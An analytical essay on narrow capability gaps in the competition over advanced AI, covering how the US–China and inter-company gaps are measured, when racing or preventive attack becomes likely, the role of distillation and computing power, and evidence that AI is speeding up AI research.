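# Narrow capability gaps, racing and preventive attack in the competition over advanced AI

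## What a narrow capability gap is and why it might be dangerous

A capability gap in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one developer's or state's AI is ahead of a rival's, measured in time, test scores or resources. The gap is narrow if the follower could plausibly overtake the leader before either wins. The term comes up mainly in discussions of the competition among companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the competition between the United States and China. Many people in both competitions expect them to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and perhaps to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all domains.

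When rivals are close, either may cut back safety work to get ahead, which makes accidents and loss of control over AI more likely. If the rivals are states, one may also attack the other's AI programme to avoid falling behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China would carry both dangers, as well as the risk of losing. Some researchers think a close race is the most dangerous kind, some fear a wide lead more, and others think the size of the gap matters less than how each side expects it to change.

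### Terms

A capability gap can be measured in months. If an American laboratory reaches a given test score in January and the best Chinese laboratory reaches it in July, the gap on that test is six months. Theorists usually express the gap as a single number. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write it as Δ, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size. Δ is zero at parity and has no upper limit.

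Whether a given gap is narrow depends on the race as well as on the gap. In the model that Roussel and colleagues built, the leader wins, when both sides take the same precautions, with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A lead of 0.1, in the model's abstract units, gives the leader a 73% chance when σ is 0.1 and only 62% when σ is 0.2. Risk-taking narrows the gap too. With σ at 0.1, a follower that races while the leader pauses, and accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, raises its own chance of winning from 27% to 62%. In practice, a six-month lead may be wide for a laboratory one month from its goal and narrow for one that is five years away.

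A gap, narrow or wide, is stable if both sides expect it to stay about the same size. Two laboratories have a narrow and stable gap if they have released similar models three months apart for years and expect to continue. A power shift is an expected change in the balance between two states, whatever the balance is today. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose military leaders were confident of beating Russia alone but feared that by 1917 they would no longer be able to win a war against Russia and France together.

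Racing means developing faster than one would without a rival, usually by cutting safety work or testing. For example, a laboratory is racing if it shortens a three-month safety test to two weeks because a competitor is about to release a model. The opposite of racing is pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of development so that safety work can keep up.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A state attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to strike, as when it sees its enemy fuelling bombers and destroys them on the runway. According to Levy, a state that preempts does not want war but thinks it has no choice, while a state that attacks preventively wants a war now because it expects a worse one later. The AI literature uses these terms loosely. In his chapter of *The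 Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND, Miles Brundage writes of "preemptive war" against a state that is close to very powerful AI, though in Levy's terms that war would be preventive. Roussel and colleagues use "Preemption" for a situation in which both sides race and neither attacks.

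First-mover advantage is the benefit of reaching a capability before others do. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of the company's own model Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws without human help. A government with sole access to such a model could break into a rival's infrastructure before the rival had fixed the flaws. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist its holder. A state would have this advantage if its AI could locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher of an enemy nuclear power, allowing the state to disarm it.

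It is unclear whether AI could ever confer that much of an advantage. James Fearon doubts it in Kreps and colleagues, because the defender can use decoys and random movements and the attacker could never test the whole operation in advance. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise attribute an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. If leaders expect to gain little from coming first, they have little reason to race or attack, even when neither side is ahead.

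### Four claims about gaps

One claim is that teams in a close race have no slack for safety, while a team with a wide lead does. It goes back to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team in the model has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, the highest score wins, and the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 0 if teams do not mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 leaves 20%. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later modelling paper, similarly suggests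 that rivals may compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability.

This claim about slack has become policy advice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could spend part of it on safety. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in an American lead, though that does not make the argument wrong. The argument is weaker because a lead lets its holder slow down but does not make it want to. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would make safety a priority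 and that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war.

The desperation claim contradicts that last assumption. On this view, a wide lead is dangerous because the follower will do almost anything to avoid being at the leader's mercy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state's bid for sole dominance in AI leads its rivals to sabotage the project. In the key passage, quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If so, wide gaps might be rare. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that attacks or threats of attack can keep a leader from rushing ahead, although an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds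 better AI, could quickly open a large gap.

A follower far behind may not be so reckless. Levy finds that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals that are pulling away, since they would probably lose, though he counts Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. A distant follower also has little to gain from neglecting safety. In the model in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower with little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The follower that gambles is highly hostile and close behind. The desperation that leads to racing therefore seems more typical of narrow gaps, and the claim that a distant follower would be reckless has to rest on sabotage, which is cheaper than war and easier to deny.

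The parity claim is that states with equal AI deter each other. It is modelled on the Cold War, when, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, fear of retaliation discouraged both sides from striking first and produced a tense but stable standoff. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the AI version, in which the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together, each under threat of sabotage if it runs ahead. But Cold War deterrence came from the ability to retaliate, which does not require equal AI. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive a rival's AGI, a state well behind in AI could still deter an invasion. Parity can also fail to deter if neither side can tell that it exists. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two sides might go to war, each believing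 it would win.

According to the shift claim, preventive war comes from the expected change in the balance of power much more than from today's gap. In Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, the strength of the motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how inferior it expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a later war is. Large and permanent shifts are more dangerous than small or temporary ones. Fast shifts are more dangerous than slow ones because they leave little time to arm, find allies or settle with the rival. Even when there is time, a settlement is hard to reach because a state that grows stronger cannot bind itself not to use its new strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

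The attacker may be the side that is ahead, because a leader whose rival is catching up is in relative decline. Mueller notes that preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and wanted to keep its advantage. But many shifts in power have passed peacefully. Britain, for example, did not fight the United States when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was a sufficient cause by itself.

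### What the claims predict

Any gap is either narrow or wide, and either stable or shifting. That gives four cases.

| Case | Slack claim (racing) | Desperation claim (attack) | Parity claim (attack) | Shift claim (attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, stable | Heavy racing for as long as the gap lasts | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Narrow, shifting | Heavy racing | Risk rises if one side starts to pull away | Low risk while the two remain close | High risk, from the side losing ground |
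| Wide, stable | The leader can afford to slow down | High risk of sabotage by the follower | Deterrence is weak | Low risk |
| Wide, shifting | Slack for now, less of it if the follower is closing | Highest risk if the gap is widening | Deterrence is weak, but improves if the gap closes | High risk if the shift is large, fast and lasting |

Racing and attack are different harms, so the claim about slack can be true alongside any of the other claims. A narrow, stable gap might well be both the most dangerous kind for safety and the least likely to lead to an attack.

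The claims conflict mainly over attack, in two cases. When the gap is wide and stable, the desperation claim predicts sabotage, while the shift claim predicts no attack. When the gap is narrow and shifting, the parity claim predicts restraint, while the shift claim predicts a serious danger of attack. The slack and desperation claims also conflict in practice. Anthropic recommends a lead of one to two years for the sake of safety, but that may be the kind of disadvantage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect a superpower not to tolerate. Building that lead would itself be a power shift, with China as the declining side.

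### Firms and states as rivals

A race among firms is easier to stop than a race among states. A government can require every company under its laws to run the same safety tests, so that none loses ground by running them. Nobody has that authority over both the United States and China, so Rendall and colleagues think regulation can sometimes curb a race to the bottom within a country but will struggle to do so between countries.

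Only states can plausibly use force. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the possible means of attack, and the targets could be data centres, chip factories, power lines or researchers. He mentions in a footnote that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals. A firm could conceivably hack a competitor, but one that bombed a competitor's data centre would face its own country's police and courts with no army to protect it. Firms are much more likely to be targets than attackers, since they own most of what a hostile state would want to destroy.

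The gap between firms can also differ greatly from the gap between states. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level depends on its distance from whoever is second, regardless of nationality. An American company two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory could not use that lead to work more safely if another American company were two weeks behind, unless their government restrained both. A company's lead also does not automatically belong to its state. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use AGI from a private laboratory, in which case they would have less to fear from an American company's success.

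### The order of assessment

Someone who has to judge how dangerous a particular gap is should keep its size apart from its expected change, because racing may depend mostly on the former and preventive attack mostly on the latter. The steps go in this order:

1. Measure the gap, separately for firms and for states, and estimate how wrong the measurement could be.
2. Judge whether the gap will last and, if not, which side is losing ground and how fast.
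3. Work out the incentive to race, given the gap, the hostility between the rivals and what each expects to gain by coming first.
4. If the rivals are states, work out the incentive to attack: what the declining side fears, what an attack could achieve and what retaliation would cost.
5. Check both incentives against the record of what companies and states have done in similar positions.
6. Choose a response, and run it back through the earlier steps, since a measure that widens a lead to make room for safety may also give the rival a reason to attack.

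## Measuring the gap between rivals

In late 2026, some analysts put the best Chinese AI models 3% behind the best American ones, while others put them as much as nine months behind. Much of the disagreement came from the use of different units, because two rivals can look close in test scores and far apart in time or resources.

### Time, test scores and resources

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of time lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to become as good as the leader is now. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because anyone can calculate them from past releases, while a forward-looking lag is a forecast.

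Backward-looking and forward-looking estimates of the gap can differ widely. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put it about five months behind the best American models. But when scaling01 extended the Chinese trend forward, it expected China to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. The range around that estimate was roughly nine to 14 months. A leader that wants to know how long it could pause needs the forward-looking figure, which is less certain.

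Many of the backward-looking figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that merges the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on this index. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far, finds the last date on which the best American score was no higher, and counts the time in between. Scores within one point count as equal. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, which is the longest lag Epoch has measured since 2023.

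The measured gap depends on what counts as catching up. In early 2026 Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It found a lag of four months when an open model counted as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. The lag was six months when the open model had to score higher.

Test scores are easier to obtain but harder to compare, because five points on a hard test can mean much more than five points on an easy one. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, corrects for difficulty with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

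p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times better odds on any given task. Epoch builds its index in a similar way. According to Epoch AI, the top score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes a difference of seven points worth about six months.

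Resources are what developers put into AI, such as chips, money and staff. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that, partly because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. According to Business Today, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI funding in the United States in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's spending.

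A developer with far more resources may still gain little advantage in capability. Epoch's rough estimates imply that xAI used about 120 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for V3.2, which came out five months later. The two models scored within a point of each other on Epoch's index.

### Current estimates of the gap between the United States and China

Some estimates compare American models with Chinese ones, and others compare closed models with open-weight ones. Their results are similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American models are closed.

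The quality of the estimates varies. Epoch, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publish their own measurements, though AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills. Most of the percentages reach the public through the press. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

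| Period | Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | US and Chinese models on the ECI | 7 months on average; lowest 4, highest 14 | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Closed and open-weight models on the ECI | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule; 8 points | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Best US and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% | Business Today |
| April 2026 | US models and DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | 8 months | CAISI |
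| July 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | AISI |
| July 2026 | US models and Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index; 4.4 to 5.3 on the ECI | scaling01 |
| October 2026 | Best US and Chinese models on benchmark scores | 3%, against 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year | The Straits Times |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index | 65 points against 47 | Tom's Hardware |
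| December 2026 | US and Chinese models | 6 to 7 months | ChinaTalk |

The lag in months has been much steadier than the percentages. The December estimate is almost the same as Epoch's average since 2023, even though Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell by four fifths during 2026. China may have gained some ground in hacking, where AISI's range has shifted down by two or three months, but Tom's Hardware warns that the overall lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens chip controls and its companies make their models harder to copy.

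Developers' own results make the gap look smaller. DeepSeek's published results suggested that V4 Pro was two months behind, while CAISI estimated eight. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two tests whose questions are not public. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but Epoch also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because open-weight developers train harder for the public ones. Moonshot reported results from 35 tests for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, 24 covered vision or work as an agent, and none covered hacking, biology or long documents.

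The gap also depends on the skill being measured. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead a ranking of how well models build web pages, but The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, where some American models score close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American institutes, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, whereas the best American models did so about 20 times. For a state worried about a rival's cyberattacks, these results matter more than any overall ranking.

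### Why 3% can be half a year

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap comes from LiveBench, a public set of questions, puzzles and tasks. Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of Anthropic's score. The gap looks larger when measured by points lost. V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points, about 14% more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's model.

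Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast the leader has been improving on the same test. A gap of 2.3 points on LiveBench is six months if the best score rises by 4.6 points a year, but one month if it rises by 2.3 points a month. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models in December 2026 did about as well across dozens of tests as American models had done six and a half months earlier. A follower can therefore score within 3% of the leader while being half a year behind it.

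Testers call a test saturated when few tasks remain unsolved, which makes further progress look slow. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro on CAISI's scale represent a fixed difference in ability, but the gap in their success rates depends on how hard the tasks are. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, CAISI's formula implies that GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On tasks that V4 Pro solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds almost always, and the gap is under three percentage points.

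CAISI's actual results look much like this. V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition and trailed by three points on another. It trailed by 33 points on abstract puzzles, by 34 on rewriting software in a different programming language, and by 39 on hacking challenges. Some of the fall from 15% to 3% in Bloomberg Intelligence's figures may likewise have come from American models nearing the maximum score, though Chinese models clearly also improved.

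The mix of tests in an index can affect the measured gap as much as their difficulty does. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months behind on Epoch's. According to scaling01, short coding problems and agentic tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index and were among Kimi K3's strongest areas.

Rankings change even faster than scores. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the race overnight, and Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Kimi K3 then ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it was ninth, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had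 released new models. In late November the best Chinese score was 28% below the best American one, although Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime. The measured lag will usually be near its highest the day before a big Chinese release and near its lowest the day after. Unlike headlines about a single release, Epoch's daily averages smooth out these swings.

Even if two states' models scored the same, the states would not be equal, because a test compares one copy of each model. A state with 16 times the computing power could run far more copies at once to write software, search for security flaws or do AI research. A model that is cheaper to run offsets some of this advantage. At advertised prices, AISI's long hacking runs cost about $85 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though Opus got further into the network. But price is only a rough guide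 to how many chips a model needs, and for a state short of chips, the number of copies it can run may matter more than the price of each.

### The gap between American companies

The leading American companies are closer to one another than to China. The table below shows the highest score that Epoch AI listed for each of five developers in late May 2026. The last column converts the differences in score into time, at a rate of 14 points a year.

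| Developer | Best released model | ECI | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

Even the order of the leading models is uncertain. Epoch AI's margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 155.8 to 167.5, which includes the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models. The order also changes often. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch found that the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. By late November Anthropic had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored between it and the best Chinese model.

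In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's room for safety work depends on how far it is ahead of its nearest rival. If that is right, an American company has two or three months at most for that work, however far the United States is ahead of China.

All these figures leave out models that developers have built but not released. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic launched the comparable Claude Fable 5 only in June. Judged by released models, Anthropic was almost three months behind OpenAI in May. But scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 on Epoch's index, which would have put Anthropic more than a month ahead. OpenAI may well have had a better unreleased model too, and outsiders could not have known.

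Unreleased models probably make the American lead over China look smaller than it is. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. That would make the lead eight or nine months. The two months are the author's personal estimate, and only the companies have the information to check it.

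### The missile gap

The United States badly misjudged a gap with a rival once before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, using a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence agencies could not see how many of these missiles the Soviet Union was making, so they estimated how many it could make. In August 1958 a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election.

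American spy satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now think only about four were operational, which means the gap favored the United States.

By then the United States had sped up its own missile programmes and arranged to station shorter-range nuclear missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. The build-up continued after the photographs settled the matter. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles. Pressure from Congress and the armed services would have produced some of these weapons anyway. But that year, after describing what satellites had revealed, President Lyndon Johnson said that "we were building things we didn't need to build".

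The 1958 estimate was wrong because it was based on what a rival could produce rather than what it would produce. Measuring an AI gap by resources alone risks a similar mistake. The American lead calculated from computing power is 13 months, about twice the lead shown by the tests.

Better measurements may not be enough to correct beliefs about the gap. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep concluding that China is catching up, although tests have consistently put its models months behind. Those Americans point to China's electricity supply, engineers or data, none of which makes up for a shortage of advanced chips. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

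American testers can download China's open-weight models and examine them directly, which is far more than the CIA could do with Soviet missiles in 1958. Chinese testers cannot do this with models that Anthropic or OpenAI keep private, so this time Beijing may have to guess at its rival's capabilities.

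## Judging whether a narrow gap will last

A narrow gap lasts as long as the follower keeps pace with the leader. Chinese developers have roughly done so since 2023, trailing American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, despite having far less computing power. Copying partly makes up for this shortage. The gap would widen if copying became harder or if the United States increased its advantage in computing power. It could also widen if AI sped up AI research most for whoever had the best AI.

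### How followers keep up

Distillation is the best-documented form of copying. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) defines it as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges, in breach of its terms of service. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that by September Anthropic had observed nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

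Distillation suits a follower that is short of chips, because the leader's data centres generate the training data. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has improved its models this way, others can freely distil from them.

Followers also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and training tasks, which often sell for far less a few months later. Methods spread through blog posts, gossip, espionage and researchers who change jobs. Once one developer has shown that something works, others know it is worth the effort. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model,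 o1, with their own.

It is uncertain how much all this contributes. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that IFP expects American computing power to provide, but there is little evidence on which to base such an estimate. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that a steady lag of a few months fits repeated copying better than independent innovation. But the lag would also be steady if Chinese developers copied nothing and expanded their computing power as fast as the Americans did.

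Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block distillation, and Anthropic reports early evidence that this has cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%. These safeguards provide a better test of how much copying matters. If it matters as much as IFP thinks, Chinese progress should slow. One of The Business Times' sources partly blames the safeguards for delays to Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

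### Computing power

In IFP's figures, 16 times the computing power gives a lead of 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so as a rule of thumb, each doubling adds about three months. By this rule, the lead stays constant as long as the ratio between the two sides' computing power does, however much both spend.

New American rules may raise the ratio. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A source told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to delay updates to existing models soon, and limits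 on computing power to delay new flagships. In the same article, the consultant Paul Triolo considers 2027 critical for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that restricting chips can preserve a lead, on the grounds that the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. That overstates the trend, since Epoch's lowest figure through the end of 2025 was four months. But the article also points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years.

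Among American companies, differences in computing power are smaller and ideas probably spread faster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. By the rule of thumb above, that difference would gain Anthropic little more than a month on OpenAI each year, even if all the money went into development.

### A simple model of the gap

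A small model shows how copying can hold a gap steady. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Let G be the gap in months of progress, where one month of progress is what the leader achieves in a month at its normal speed. The leader gains 12 months of progress a year. The follower gains 6 on its own, and copying closes the gap at a rate of 1 per year, so a follower that is 6 months behind gains another 6 months a year by copying. The gap therefore changes at the rate

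dG/dt = 12 − 6 − G = 6 − G

A gap of more than 6 months shrinks, and a smaller one grows. At 6 months the gap is stable because both sides advance at the same speed.

If the leader slows to 9 months of progress a year, the follower starts to catch up, but it then has less left to copy, so it slows down too. The gap settles at 3 months, with both sides advancing at 9 months a year. Half of this adjustment takes about eight months.

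Suppose now that AI speeds up the leader's research, and that each month of lead adds *a* months of progress a year to the leader's speed. Then

dG/dt = 6 − (1 − a)G

If *a* is below 1, copying still offsets the leader's added speed, and the gap settles at a stable size. If *a* is 1 or more, the leader's speed rises with its lead at least as fast as copying closes the gap, so the gap grows without limit.

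| Change to the model | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Leader slows to 9 months of progress a year | 3 months |
| Leader slows to 6 | Parity |
| Copying works half as fast | 12 months |
| Copying stops | Never: the gap grows by 6 months every year |
| Leader speeds up to 24 and stays there | 18 months |
| Each month of lead adds 0.5 to the leader's speed | 12 months |
| Each month of lead adds 1 or more | Never |

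A leader can thus double its speed without escaping its follower. A runaway lead requires its speed to keep rising as the lead grows.

### Would a slower leader lose its lead?

ChinaTalk argues that if the United States slowed down, China would slow down too, because it depends on the leader much as the follower does in the model. People often assume instead that China would carry on at the same speed and overtake the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would grow from 6 or 7 months to 13 or 14 if it could not follow the United States.

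In one scenario, the government limits companies' use of resources such as computing power or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. IFP's figures are consistent with this. Halving American computing power would cut the computing advantage from 16 times to 8, and the lead without distillation from 13 months to just under 10. If distillation still closed half of that gap, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 5.

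In the other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap to hold or widen. In the simple model it would grow from six months to twelve, but only if the follower learned everything from released models, and a stolen model or leaked method can reach China before any release.

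The simple model and ChinaTalk differ on what would happen if copying stopped. ChinaTalk gives a fixed lag of 13 to 14 months, which IFP derives from a fixed ratio of computing power. In the simple model, the follower's own speed is only half the leader's, so the gap exceeds 13 months a little over a year after copying stops and keeps growing. If the simple model is right, blocking distillation would be much more provocative, because it would start a lasting power shift rather than give the United States a one-off gain of about half a year. Which prediction is closer to the truth depends on whether China can expand its computing power as fast as the United States does.

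ChinaTalk also warns that the new safeguards may not stop all copying. Resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, its actions stay visible even if its reasoning is hidden, and a follower can check copied code by running it. Coding is the skill China seems to have copied most, and the one that matters most for automating AI research.

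If the safeguards work, delaying releases will slow China less, because its developers will already be learning less from each new model. The lead would start out larger, but more of it would depend on how fast the leader itself advances.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

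Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so partly to avoid speeding up other developers, which suggests that it sees copying as a real risk. Outsiders could also have missed the acceleration itself. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed.

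AI's share of the credit may be smaller than METR thinks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Doubling research labour alone raises progress by only 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles it. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this brings AI's share below half. The formula also casts doubt on what Anthropic's employees told METR. Users of the company's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If all research labour had become that much more productive, progress would have nearly quadrupled even without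 extra computing power.

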